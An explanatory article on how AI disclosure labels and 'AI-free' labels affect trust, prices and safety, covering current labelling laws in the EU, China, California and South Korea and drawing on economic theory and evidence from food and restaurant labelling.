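# Effects of AI disclosure labels and AI-free labels on trust, markets and safety

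## What the labels say and where AI labels are now required

An AI disclosure label states that a seller used artificial intelligence to make a product, or that a user is dealing with an AI system and not a person. An AI-free label claims that no AI was used to make the product. Both kinds became common after 2022, once chatbots and image generators could produce work that people could not reliably tell from a human's. The European Union, China, South Korea and California now require some form of AI disclosure, while AI-free labels are voluntary. Researchers and regulators disagree about how either kind affects sales, prices, buyers' trust and the safety of the AI systems on offer.

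Food labeling raised many of the same issues earlier. Since 2022, US rules have required food makers to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients, the official term for most genetically modified (GMO) ones, while other makers pay for a private "non-GMO" seal. Economists have had years to measure how those labels affected sales and prices, so people on every side of the AI debate often cite food labels.

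### Four kinds of label

The word "label" covers statements with quite different content.

| Kind | Content | Food example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure label | The product contains something, or its maker produced it in a certain way | "Bioengineered" on a can of sweetcorn | "AI-generated" beside a chatbot's answer |
| Absence label | The maker did not use something | "Non-GMO" on a cereal box | "AI-free" on the cover of a novel |
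| Warning label | The product may cause harm | The cancer warning that US law required on foods with the sweetener saccharin from 1977 to 2000 | The notice, compulsory in California, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| Graded label | The product's rank on a measure of quality or safety | The hygiene grade in a New York restaurant window | The risk ratings that the non-profit Common Sense Media gives AI products for children |

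An AI-free certification is an absence label that a certifying body grants under a written standard. The body may or may not check that the seller complies.

Disclosure labels such as "bioengineered" on a can of sweetcorn or "AI-generated" under a picture don't indicate harm. Shoppers may still take them as warnings, reasoning that nobody would force a company to print them unless something were wrong with the product. That inference might be mistaken, and much of the dispute over AI labels is about how many people make it.

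### What buyers cannot see

A process attribute is a fact about how someone made a product, which may or may not change the product itself. A hen's living conditions are a process attribute of its eggs, and a novelist's use of a language model (an AI system that writes text) is a process attribute of the novel. That novel might be better than, worse than or indistinguishable from one written without AI.

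Process attributes are usually also credence attributes, meaning qualities that buyers cannot check even after use. A shopper can see an apple's colour before buying it and learn its taste by eating it, but cannot tell either way whether the grower sprayed the tree. Similarly, a reader can finish a novel without knowing whether AI wrote part of it. Labels matter most for credence attributes because buyers have nothing else to go on, which also makes these attributes the easiest for sellers to lie about.

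The safety of an AI system concerns what the system does, not how its developer built it, so it is not a process attribute. For an ordinary user, though, it is very nearly a credence attribute. Suppose one chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and a rival does so in 1 out of 1,000. Someone who has 200 conversations with the safer chatbot will see no dangerous answer with probability $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{200}$, about 98%. For the rival, the probability is $(1 - 1/1{,}000)^{200}$, about 82%. Most users of the more dangerous chatbot will therefore never notice anything wrong with it. To tell the two apart, they would need a test that someone else had run on far more conversations than any user has.

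### Willingness to pay

Researchers usually measure a label's effect as a change in willingness to pay, the most a buyer would pay for a product. If a reader would pay up to \$20 for a novel but only \$14 for the same novel with "written with AI" on the cover, the label has cut that reader's willingness to pay by 30%. A drop like this, caused by the label and not by any difference in quality or safety, is called a stigma effect.

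Such numbers come from surveys or from real choices, and the two methods don't always give the same results. In a survey, people state what they would pay or pick between imaginary products, without giving anything up as they would in a real choice. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI art is worthless may also want to appear to have good taste.

Experimenters can bring in real money with a simple auction. Each participant writes down a bid for the product, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. Participants who bid at least that price buy the product at the drawn price. Because the bid decides whether people buy but not what they pay, their best policy is to bid exactly what the product is worth to them. Someone who values a print at \$12 could end up paying \$14 if they bid \$15, or miss the chance to buy it for \$10 if they bid \$9. Sales records are even better evidence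 about actual shoppers, but a fair comparison has to account for any differences between sellers who disclose AI and those who don't. Steam, the big online shop for computer games, has developers disclose their use of generative AI on the game's page, so it offers a rare record of this kind.

### Three statements about one app

A label about AI could mean that the maker used it, that the maker did not use it, or that an AI system passed a safety test. People often confuse these meanings, for example by wrongly taking "no AI" to mean "safe".

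Three companies sell hypothetical apps that answer questions about which medicines are dangerous to combine. The first app uses a good language model, the second uses a poor one, and the third uses no AI and looks up answers in a list that pharmacists wrote some years ago. An independent laboratory asks each app the same 500 questions and counts the dangerously wrong answers. The good model gets 3 wrong, the list gets 20 wrong because several drugs have come onto the market since it was written, and the poor model gets 60 wrong.

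Under a disclosure rule the two language-model apps carry identical labels, though one makes twenty times as many dangerous errors as the other. The third company can truthfully print "AI-free" on an app that is safer than one rival and more dangerous than the other. A buyer who sorts the apps by whether they use AI gets two groups, and neither grouping matches the order of safety. Only the laboratory's count does. (The good app could even display "AI-generated answers" and "AI-free artwork" side by side, if a person drew its pictures.)

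An "AI-free" label could still be a crude hint about safety if apps with AI were on average more dangerous than apps without it, and a buyer with no better information might reasonably use it. But whether they are more dangerous would have to be checked separately for each kind of product, and the answer could change whenever a developer releases a new model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Article 50 contains the labelling duties, which apply to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. People who use AI for private purposes have no duties under the Act.

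The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers, explains that providers of chatbots and other systems that converse with people must make sure users know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. This doesn't apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, an exception the Commission wants authorities to interpret narrowly. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must put a machine-readable mark in the output so that software can detect its origin. Source code and ordinary editing help are exempt from this marking rule.

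Deployers have the duties that the public is most likely to notice. They must tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. They must also visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that could pass as a genuine record of people, places or events. An invisible mark from the provider does not satisfy this duty. The subject of a deepfake need not exist if it plausibly could, so the rule would seem to cover a hotel advertisement showing a convincing room that was never built. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work.

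Deployers must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or health. They are exempt if someone takes legal responsibility for publishing the text and either a competent person has reviewed its substance, which takes more than a spell-check, or an editor has exercised real control over it.

These definitions leave out much of what people buy, so the AI Act will not bring "made with AI" labels to shops across Europe. Under Article 50, a publisher does not have to put a visible label on a novel written largely by a language model, because the novel does not inform the public on a matter of public interest. A games studio does not have to visibly label an AI-generated dragon in a computer game, because the dragon is not a deepfake. The model's provider must still embed a machine-readable mark in both.

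Almost all of these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed only the machine-readable mark, and only for systems already on the market before that date. Their providers had until 2 December 2026, and that grace period is now over (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Content from before 2 August does not need to be labelled retroactively.

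The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles some cases, mainly those where one company supplies both the general-purpose model and the system built on it.

Two further documents explain how to comply. The first is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began, but the guidelines were to apply only once formally adopted in every official language. By 5 November, the official publication page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted. The second is a voluntary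 code of practice, published on 10 June, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign the code can point to it as proof that they mark and label properly, while those that don't must prove it some other way and can expect more requests for information. The Commission has also proposed standard "AI-generated" icons, which law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026) reproduces for companies designing visible labels.

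### China

China's rules are older and affect more of what people see in everyday browsing. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require AI services to add two kinds of label. The explicit label is one users can plainly perceive, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, and services must add it where an earlier regulation on synthetic media calls for one. The implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and records the provider's name or code and a reference number. The government released the measures together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

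Platforms must check what their users upload. If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no such label but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must tell viewers that the content *may* be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This last category is unusual because a detection error can put a disclosure label on work whose author used no AI.

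Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter or forge a label. One sizeable gap is that a user can ask a service for output with no explicit label, and the service may agree if it has clearly stated the user's labelling duties and keeps the logs for at least six months. The measures set no fines themselves, and regulators punish breaches under other laws. Companies still seem to have complied quickly. When the rules took effect, Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that Qingyan, a chatbot from Zhipu AI, had begun to display an "AI-generated" notice and attach a disclaimer to any text users copied from it.

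### California and South Korea

California has moved away from visible labels. When its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, it required providers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users to offer users a visible label on images, video and audio, embed a hidden one, and supply a free tool for detecting content from their own system. A bill called SB 1000 changed the law, effective immediately, on 30 September. According to *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the bill removed the requirement to offer a visible label but kept the hidden label and the free tool. It also removed the million-user threshold, so the law now covers small providers too. The law has never covered text.

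Unlike a visible "AI-generated" notice, the hidden label must identify the provider, the name and version of the system, and the time of creation. A person who ran a picture through the free tool could then look up that version's safety record, if one had been published, but few shoppers will do so.

Before SB 1000, the *California AI Transparency Act* made providers liable for \$5,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance counted as a separate violation, according to the National Law Review. SB 1000 added a \$50,000 penalty for providers who falsely present a system as assistive technology, which is exempt until 2029.

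Some narrower Californian laws still require visible disclosure. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. The advertising industry had opposed it, arguing that it would severely burden ordinary commercial speech, according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). From 2027 large businesses will also have to disclose their AI chatbots, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026).

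South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer products or services built on generative AI, or on "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, must tell users in advance. They must also label what generative systems produce, and make the label clear where the result is hard to distinguish from reality. The maximum fine for failing to give advance notice is 30 million won (roughly \$20,000), far below the European figure. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

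### The question these rules leave open

None of these disclosure duties requires a company to publish its system's safety test results. In the EU's AI Act, the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closest to a safety test. The EU postponed those requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, but the same amending law left most of the labelling duties on schedule.

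The Commission's stated purpose for disclosure is more modest than safety. It is to let people know when they are dealing with AI so that they can adjust how far they trust it. Whether labels favour safer systems depends on how people adjust. They might trust well-tested systems more than untested ones and press companies for evidence. Or they might trust everything labelled "AI" less by about the same amount. In that case, a developer who spends money on making a system safer gains nothing over a rival who doesn't, and both lose customers to products without AI, whether or not those products are any safer.

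## The view that labels help buyers reward better products

Buyers cannot pay more for a safer or healthier product if they cannot tell which one it is. Supporters of labels see this as the main reason makers of better products go unrewarded, and see labels as the obvious fix. Economists developed the theory between 1970 and 1981. The best-known evidence comes from restaurants in Los Angeles and supermarkets in Chile.

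### How bad products drive out good ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how bad used cars ("lemons" in American slang) can drive good ones off the market. Sellers know whether their cars run well, but buyers don't, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price, which depends on the average quality of the cars on offer. Owners of the best cars find that price too low and keep them. This lowers the average quality, so buyers offer less. Owners of the next-best cars then stop selling too, and the process repeats.

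In Akerlof's numerical example, the cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. If those numbers are thousands of dollars, a car of quality 1.2 is worth \$1,200 to its owner. Every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should change hands. But if the price is \$1,000, only owners who value their car at \$1,000 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth \$500 to its owner and \$750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay \$1,000. No other price works either. At any price $p$ up to \$2,000, the average car on offer is worth $p/2$ to its owner and only $0.75p$ to a buyer. Above \$2,000 every owner sells, but the average car is worth only \$1,500 to a buyer. No cars sell, and the missed gain averages \$500 per car.

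Real markets rarely vanish like this, but a milder version of the problem is common. Akerlof argued that when buyers judge a product by the average of its kind, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the whole group rather than to the seller who provided it. A developer who halves a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers improves the reputation of chatbots in general only slightly, and every rival benefits too. The market for AI systems is similar enough to Akerlof's used-car market that Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, ran a lemons experiment with AI systems in place of cars.

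Akerlof also listed safeguards that markets develop, such as guarantees, licences for doctors, and brand names. Customers disappointed by a brand can retaliate by no longer buying it. This works well for hamburgers but much less well for credence attributes, because someone who never notices a chatbot's dangerous answers has no reason to retaliate. Supporters of labels think labels can help buyers with these attributes where brands can't.

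### Why silence can become a bad sign

Sellers of good products want to prove their quality, and if they can do so cheaply, the market might correct itself without a regulator. Grossman (1981) showed how in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using boxes of apples as an example.

A box may hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows the number. The seller may say nothing, or say something vague, but may not lie. Suppose the seller says there are at least six apples. If there were seven or more, the seller could truthfully have said "at least seven" and received a higher offer, so the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number, unless the box is empty, in which case saying nothing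 brings the same offer.

Economists call it unraveling when sellers of good products reveal their quality until buyers take silence as a bad sign. Grossman showed that this works even on a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with before and never will again, because buyers only need to ask why the seller didn't say more.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may hide any of them but not falsify them. The buyer does best to assume that anything hidden is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to hide nothing. Milgrom then limited how much the buyer could take in, which makes the model more like a real label. The salesman now reports only the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. If a chatbot company printed its best 3 test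 results out of 20, the buyer would assume that the other 17 were no better than the worst of those 3. A short label can still be informative, as long as buyers know how much it leaves out.

Grossman also considered qualities that are too costly to describe or check, such as how well a factory built a car. In these cases the seller can guarantee a result instead. For example, a lawyer who charges \$10,000 for a win and \$1,000 for a loss doesn't need to explain a long record of past cases to the client. Similarly, an AI developer could in principle promise to pay for any damage its system caused. But the simple version of the argument assumes that buyers cannot affect the chance of failure, and a chatbot's answers depend a lot on what its users type.

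### An example with five sellers

Five sellers offer products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers will pay \$1 per unit of quality. Each seller can prove the quality of its product or stay silent. Buyers know the five qualities but can't tell the silent sellers apart, so they offer each one a price based on the average quality of the products whose sellers are still silent.

| Sellers still silent | Price of a silent product | What the best silent seller would get by disclosing for free | What it would get if disclosure cost \$0.60 |
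|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | \$3.00 | \$5.00 | \$4.40 |
| 1, 2, 3 | \$2.00 | \$3.00 | \$2.40 |
| 1, 2 | \$1.50 | \$2.00 | \$1.40 |
| 1 | \$1.00 | \$1.00 | \$0.40 |

When disclosure is free, sellers 5 and 4 both gain by leaving the silent group, which lowers the group's average to \$2. Seller 3 then leaves, followed by seller 2. Seller 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, but buyers know its quality because it is the only one left.

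If disclosure costs \$0.60, perhaps for a laboratory test, the process stops early. Seller 2 would make \$1.40 by disclosing and \$1.50 by staying silent, so sellers 1 and 2 both stay silent. The worst product on the market then sells for 50% more than it is worth. The usual argument for mandatory disclosure is that this cost leads sellers to stay silent about the products that buyers most need to know about.

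The argument is weaker than it looks. Buyers here pay \$3 in total for two products that are together worth \$3, so as a group they lose nothing. A mandate would correct the two prices, but it would also make sellers 1 and 2 spend another \$1.20 between them on tests. Seller 2's silence also depends on how much buyers offer for unlabeled products. If they offered only \$1, seller 2 would disclose voluntarily, since it would keep \$1.40 after paying for the test.

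The case for a mandate is much stronger if buyers keep paying \$3 for any product without a label. Only sellers 4 and 5 would then gain by spending \$0.60 to disclose, and buyers would pay \$9 for the other three products, which are worth \$6. A mandate would end that \$3 overcharge but add \$1.80 in testing costs. It could also be worthwhile where a bad product harms people other than its buyer, because the price doesn't reflect their losses. A government might even help without a mandate, by setting a standard test that made disclosure cheaper. If buyers do pay less for unlabeled products, seller 2 would disclose voluntarily at any cost below \$0.50.

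Grossman himself drew the opposite conclusion from his theorem, arguing that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary if disclosure costs nothing. He also pointed out that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" in extending his policy conclusion to that case.

### When the argument holds

Labels can help buyers reward better products only if someone can verify what the labels claim. Grossman's example of a claim that can't be verified is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, since nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "Our AI is safe" is too vague in the same way, while "dangerously wrong on 3 of 500 questions in an independent test" is specific enough to check. "No AI used" is also precise, but a finished novel may contain no reliable evidence of whether the claim is true.

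Milgrom's result also requires buyers to notice when a seller is withholding information and to treat that as a bad sign. Noticing is hard for someone choosing an app in half a minute. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing the research on disclosure, report that unraveling is often incomplete in practice. Sellers disclose selectively, delay or bury bad news, and complicate their products to make important facts harder to find. With voluntary nutrition labels, makers of good products tend to disclose and makers of bad ones often don't.

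To help buyers reward better products, a label must reflect what buyers value, and this is the condition AI labels seem most likely to fail. In the five-seller example, the label shows quality directly, so a better product always gets a better label. An "AI-generated" label is the same on good and bad systems, as with the medicine apps, and a developer can avoid it only by giving up AI or hiding its use. If buyers object to the use of AI itself, as many do with novels and paintings, the label does reflect what they value and the argument holds. If they mainly want accurate or safe products, they need a label that grades those qualities.

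### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but diners had rarely seen the results. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) used the change as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. They compared restaurants' inspection scores and revenue before and after the cards appeared, and compared hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California.

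Jin and Leslie found what the theory predicts. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1% at those with a C, and inspection scores went up. The higher scores are weak evidence that restaurants became cleaner, because an inspector may be reluctant to give an 89 when a 90 would earn an A. The hospital data are stronger evidence, and from them Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards had cut admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. They also estimated that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the fall, so restaurants must have become cleaner too.

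Restaurant hygiene cards were for years the standard example of a label that saved people from harm. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the evidence using fuller hospital data and records of legally reportable illnesses, and the 20% fall in illness did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the cards were introduced, so illness was unusually high and would have fallen anyway. When they ran the same test on other southern Californian counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found the same "effect".

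The re-analysis is convincing on illness. It leaves in place the finding that diners respond to grades and that restaurants try to earn better ones. But the Los Angeles results no longer show that a label made anyone safer, even though the grades were based on inspections and displayed where customers would see them.

### Warning labels in Chile

The evidence from Chile is stronger. Since June 2016, makers of packaged food there have had to print a warning on the front of any product that exceeds a set concentration of sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied the effect on breakfast cereal. They followed 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, from May 2015 to March 2018.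 Of the 94 cereals in their data, 55 received at least one warning.

Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26.4% relative to sales of those without one, and the gap lasted through the end of the data. The gap can overstate the fall in labelled sales, because a shopper who switches lowers one group's sales and raises the other's. If every lost sale of a labelled cereal became a sale of an unlabelled one, labelled sales would have fallen by around half the gap.

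To find out why people switched, Barahona and colleagues asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to guess how much sugar and how many calories each cereal contained. Their guesses were fairly good for sugar (a correlation of 0.76 with the truth) but poor for calories (0.26). Sales of cereals that people had wrongly thought low in calories fell by about 40% relative to unlabelled ones and stayed down. Cereals that people already knew were high in calories lost some sales at first but had recovered after six months. Shoppers apparently reacted to learning something new from a label, rather than simply to seeing a warning on the box.

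Producers also changed their recipes. Of 55 cereals over the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were under it by 2018, and 8 of those had almost exactly 350 kilocalories. Nine of the 27 cereals over the sugar limit also fell below it. Producers often replaced sugar with sweeteners such as maltitol, stevia or sucralose.

Labelled cereals also became 5.5% cheaper relative to unlabelled ones. Pachali and colleagues had earlier found that warnings made labelled cereals more expensive. In the *Supplement to "Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies"* (2023), Barahona, Otero and Otero attribute the disagreement mostly to the choice of products. The earlier study covered 14 cereals, only three of them unlabelled, and when they limited their data to the same 14, the price difference disappeared. They also found that no cereal had been withdrawn from sale.

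Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market and ran it in stages to separate the buyers' part of the effect from the producers'. The gains are in dollars per shopper per year and combine health, price and taste.

| Stage | Gain per shopper per year |
|---|---|
| Buyers switch, and producers change nothing | \$0.27 |
| Producers also change prices | \$0.25 |
| Producers also change recipes | \$0.46 |

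Buyers' switching alone was worth about 1.1% of what people spend on cereal, and the whole policy about 1.8%. The rest of the gain came from producers changing their recipes, which also benefited shoppers who never looked at a label. Recipe changes also affect the best limit for requiring a label. In a simplified model with sugar labels only, that limit is 16.5 grams per 100 grams if recipes never change, but 8.5 grams if producers can respond, because a tighter limit gives them more reason to cut sugar.

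The gains are small, at under 50 cents a year for someone who spends about \$25 on cereal. Perfect knowledge of every cereal's contents would have brought about twelve times as much. The dollar figures rest on assumptions, such as that a reformulated cereal tastes the same, and the study didn't measure weight or health. It had no comparison group unaffected by the law, which applied to all of Chile at once. The law also restricted advertising of labelled foods to children and banned their sale in schools, but those rules applied to every labelled cereal, so they don't easily explain why the losses fell mostly on the cereals people had misjudged.

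A later paper, *Single-Threshold Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2024), extended the work to all the food that Walmart sells in Chile. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell by 6%. Again the fall came partly from shoppers' choices and partly from new recipes. People switched to a different cereal or bread but did not give up cereal for fruit. In soft drinks, where people's guesses about sugar were almost perfect, the gap in sales between labelled and unlabelled drinks was about 10%, well under half the gap for cereal.

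Whether makers changed a recipe depended on how much the change cost. They brought virtually all yogurts that had been over the sugar limit below it, because a sweetener can replace the sugar. They did this with only 5% of cookies, because sugar gives a cookie its bulk and without it the cookie may crumble. In categories that made up 59% of spending, nearly every product had a warning or nearly none did, so the labels gave shoppers little help in choosing between products in the same category.

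Chile's warnings are good evidence for a particular kind of label. They were based on a measured quantity that shoppers cared about and often misjudged, and a producer could remove a warning by making a healthier product. The effect was modest even though these conditions are close to what the theory requires.

### The claim to know

Some supporters would keep labels even if they never changed sales or quality. They think people have a right to know certain facts about what they buy and whom they are dealing with, whatever they then decide. Surgeons explain the risks of an operation even though most patients go ahead with it. A Muslim shopper wants to know whether meat is halal even if it tastes the same. A company that lets someone confide in a chatbot they believe is a human counsellor deceives that person, even if the advice is excellent.

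If labels are justified by a right to know, a label may succeed without changing sales, but it fails if most people misread it, because they then believe something false. This justification also helps with an objection that the economic argument has trouble with, which is that some people are happier not knowing. Barahona and colleagues note that their measure of welfare excludes cases where "ignorance is bliss", such as someone who would enjoy breakfast more without knowing about the calories. A defender of the right to know can accept that such people exist and reply that they, not the manufacturer, should decide whether to look.

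The difficulty is to say which facts people have a claim to. Every product has countless process attributes, and a novelist may have used AI to write whole chapters, to suggest a title or only to check the spelling. Widespread interest in a fact may not be enough. In 1996 a US federal appeals court blocked a Vermont law that required labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, on the ground that consumer curiosity alone does not justify forcing a company to make even an accurate statement. (Vermont later tried again with a label for GMO food.)

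A more defensible limit is to require disclosure where silence would leave people with a false belief that they would object to once they learned the truth. A chatbot that passes for a person and a fake video of a politician both meet that test. A computer-generated dragon in a game probably doesn't, since no player thinks it is real, though some players might object to learning that no artist drew it. Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets roughly this limit.

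## The view that labels mark a product as suspect

Labels can also create false beliefs. A shopper who reads "genetically modified" on a bag of potatoes may conclude that the potatoes are dangerous, although scientists have found no evidence that GM food harms health. Critics of labels argue that this mistake is common, and that it costs honest sellers money without making anyone safer. *Process Labeling of Food* (2015), a review for the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology by a task force led by the economist Kent Messer, advised governments to require labels about how food is made only where science has shown that the product harms health.

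### The argument in steps

A drop in what buyers will pay counts as a stigma effect only if the label itself caused it, rather than the fact it discloses. A vegetarian who puts back a soup after reading "beef stock" on the tin has an informed preference, because they would object to the stock however they learned of it. Someone who puts back potatoes because they mistake "genetically modified" for a safety warning is reacting to a warning that isn't on the label.

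The argument that labels stigmatise good products has four steps:

1. The process does not make the product worse or more dangerous.
2. Buyers can't check the process or its effects, so they treat the label as a clue to things it doesn't mention, such as safety.
3. They take the clue as bad news.
4. They pay less for labelled products or avoid them, and good products lose about as much as bad ones.

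If all four hold, a company gains more by dropping or hiding the process than by using it well. Retailers may stop stocking labelled goods, and people often trust work less once its maker admits to using AI.

Step 1 is well supported for GM food but can't be assumed for AI. Of the two medicine apps that used language models, one made fewer dangerous errors than the AI-free app and the other made more. Step 4 can fail too. In Chile, shoppers mainly turned away from the cereals they had misjudged, because the warnings there were based on a measured quantity.

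Steps 2 and 3 could happen in several ways, and the evidence for each is different. Buyers might think a product is dangerous because the state requires a label on it. A "free from" label on one product might make buyers value products without it less. Or buyers might dislike the process itself, regardless of its effect on the product.

### Whether a compulsory label implies danger

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argued that mandatory GMO labels would lead many shoppers to suspect that officials and scientists thought something was wrong with the food. Shoppers would have some reason to infer this, since governments do require labels on cigarettes.

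Costanigro and Lusk (2014) tested this view in two experiments, reported in *The signaling effect of mandatory labels on genetically engineered food*. In the first, people chose between apples. One group saw "contains" GMO labels, as under a mandate, and another saw voluntary "does not contain" labels. A control group saw no mention of GMOs, only decoy labels about ripening with ethylene, a gas that fruit gives off naturally. Everyone then answered questions about how safe they thought GMOs were and how much they worried about them. The groups showed no consistent difference in concern.

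The second experiment used a box of Cheerios. Half the participants saw the ordinary box, and the other half saw one with "partially produced with genetic engineering" in small print at the bottom. People in the second group clicked on the label when asked which parts of the box they liked least, but afterwards they were no more worried about GMOs than people who had seen the ordinary box.

These results count only weakly against Sunstein's claim. Each group had about 200 people, which gives only an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A more serious problem is that no government had required the labels, and the participants knew they were taking a survey. Lusk (2014), in *Might consumers interpret GMO labels as a warning label?*, conceded that a researcher probably can't imitate a real law and the press coverage and argument around it. The experiments tested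 whether seeing the words alarms people, while Sunstein was worried about what people would conclude from the law.

Later evidence suggests that shoppers do take a label as a sign of official approval or concern. *How GMO Labels Affect Customer Decision Making with Food Purchases* (Stone, 2022) describes four studies by Youngju Kim, SunAh Kim and Neeraj Arora, one of which varied the look of the GMO logo. A green logo may come across as an endorsement and a yellow one as a caution. People who saw a positive logo were less negative about GMOs than people who saw a neutral one, and the design most influenced people without strong opinions. Since both logos gave the same information, the difference must have come from what people took the design to mean. The US "bioengineered" logo is positive, while Brazil uses a yellow triangle that resembles a caution sign.

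Evidence about labelling laws is mixed. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* (Yeh, Gómez and Kaiser, 2019) cites a survey in which people who believed that a GMO labelling law existed were less willing to eat GM food, though people who already distrust GM food may be quicker to assume that the state regulates it. The paper also cites evidence that opposition to GMOs fell in Vermont after a labelling law took effect there.

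### How "free from" labels affect everything else

Dairy farmers can inject cows with rbST, a synthetic version of a natural hormone, to raise milk yield. The US Food and Drug Administration considers milk from treated cows harmless, but some dairies label theirs "rbST-free". Kanter, Messer and Kaiser (2009), in *Does Production Labeling Stigmatize Conventional Milk?*, tested whether the label made people value ordinary milk less.

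Kanter and colleagues varied the order in which participants saw the different milks. Participants who saw ordinary milk first valued it without having the hormone in mind, while those who saw it after "rbST-free" milk may have wondered what the ordinary carton contained. The ordinary milk was the same for both groups, so any difference in how they valued it must come from the label. The study found that people were willing to pay significantly less for ordinary milk once they had seen the rbST-free kind.

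They also pointed out that producers as a whole can lose from such a label, because ordinary milk makes up most of the market. Suppose a dairy sells 1,000 cartons a day, 100 of them hormone-free. If the label adds 50 cents to the price of each of those 100 but takes 10 cents off each of the other 900, the dairy gains \$50 and loses \$90.

Shoppers who value unlabelled milk less take the missing label as a sign that the seller has something to hide, as in unraveling. But when the hidden fact doesn't affect quality, they penalise sellers whose products have nothing wrong with them. Buyers can also be wrong about the fact itself. US rules forbid hormones in all poultry, so a chicken labelled "no hormones" must also carry a statement that federal regulations prohibit them. WATTAgNet's *Food labels, even redundant ones, matter to consumers* covers a working paper, co-written by Lusk, in which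 most people would pay extra for non-GMO sea salt, although salt has no genes to modify.

Yeh and colleagues adapted the milk design to strawberries, apples and potatoes and got a different result. They randomly assigned 1,306 people to six groups and asked whether they would buy each product at the usual market price. The produce had no label, a "Genetically Modified" label or a "Not Genetically Modified" label. Each group saw two of these versions in turn and could not go back to change an answer. The table gives the share of people willing to buy, adjusted for differences between participants.

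| Version of the product | Seen first | Seen after "Genetically Modified" | Seen after "Not Genetically Modified" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 65.2% | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| "Not Genetically Modified" | 78.7% | 80.3% | – |
| "Genetically Modified" | 41.5% | – | 39.5% |

Seeing the "not GM" label first did not significantly change demand for unlabelled produce. The only significant change was among people who had just seen produce labelled GM. They became much keener on unlabelled produce and bought it about as readily as produce labelled "not GM". They seem to have concluded that anything without the GM label was GM-free. If so, a disclosure mandate makes "not GM" seals nearly worthless, because shoppers take the absence of a GM label to mean the same thing. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the milk result didn't recur because American shoppers had known "not GM" labels for years and no longer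 drew conclusions from them about other food.

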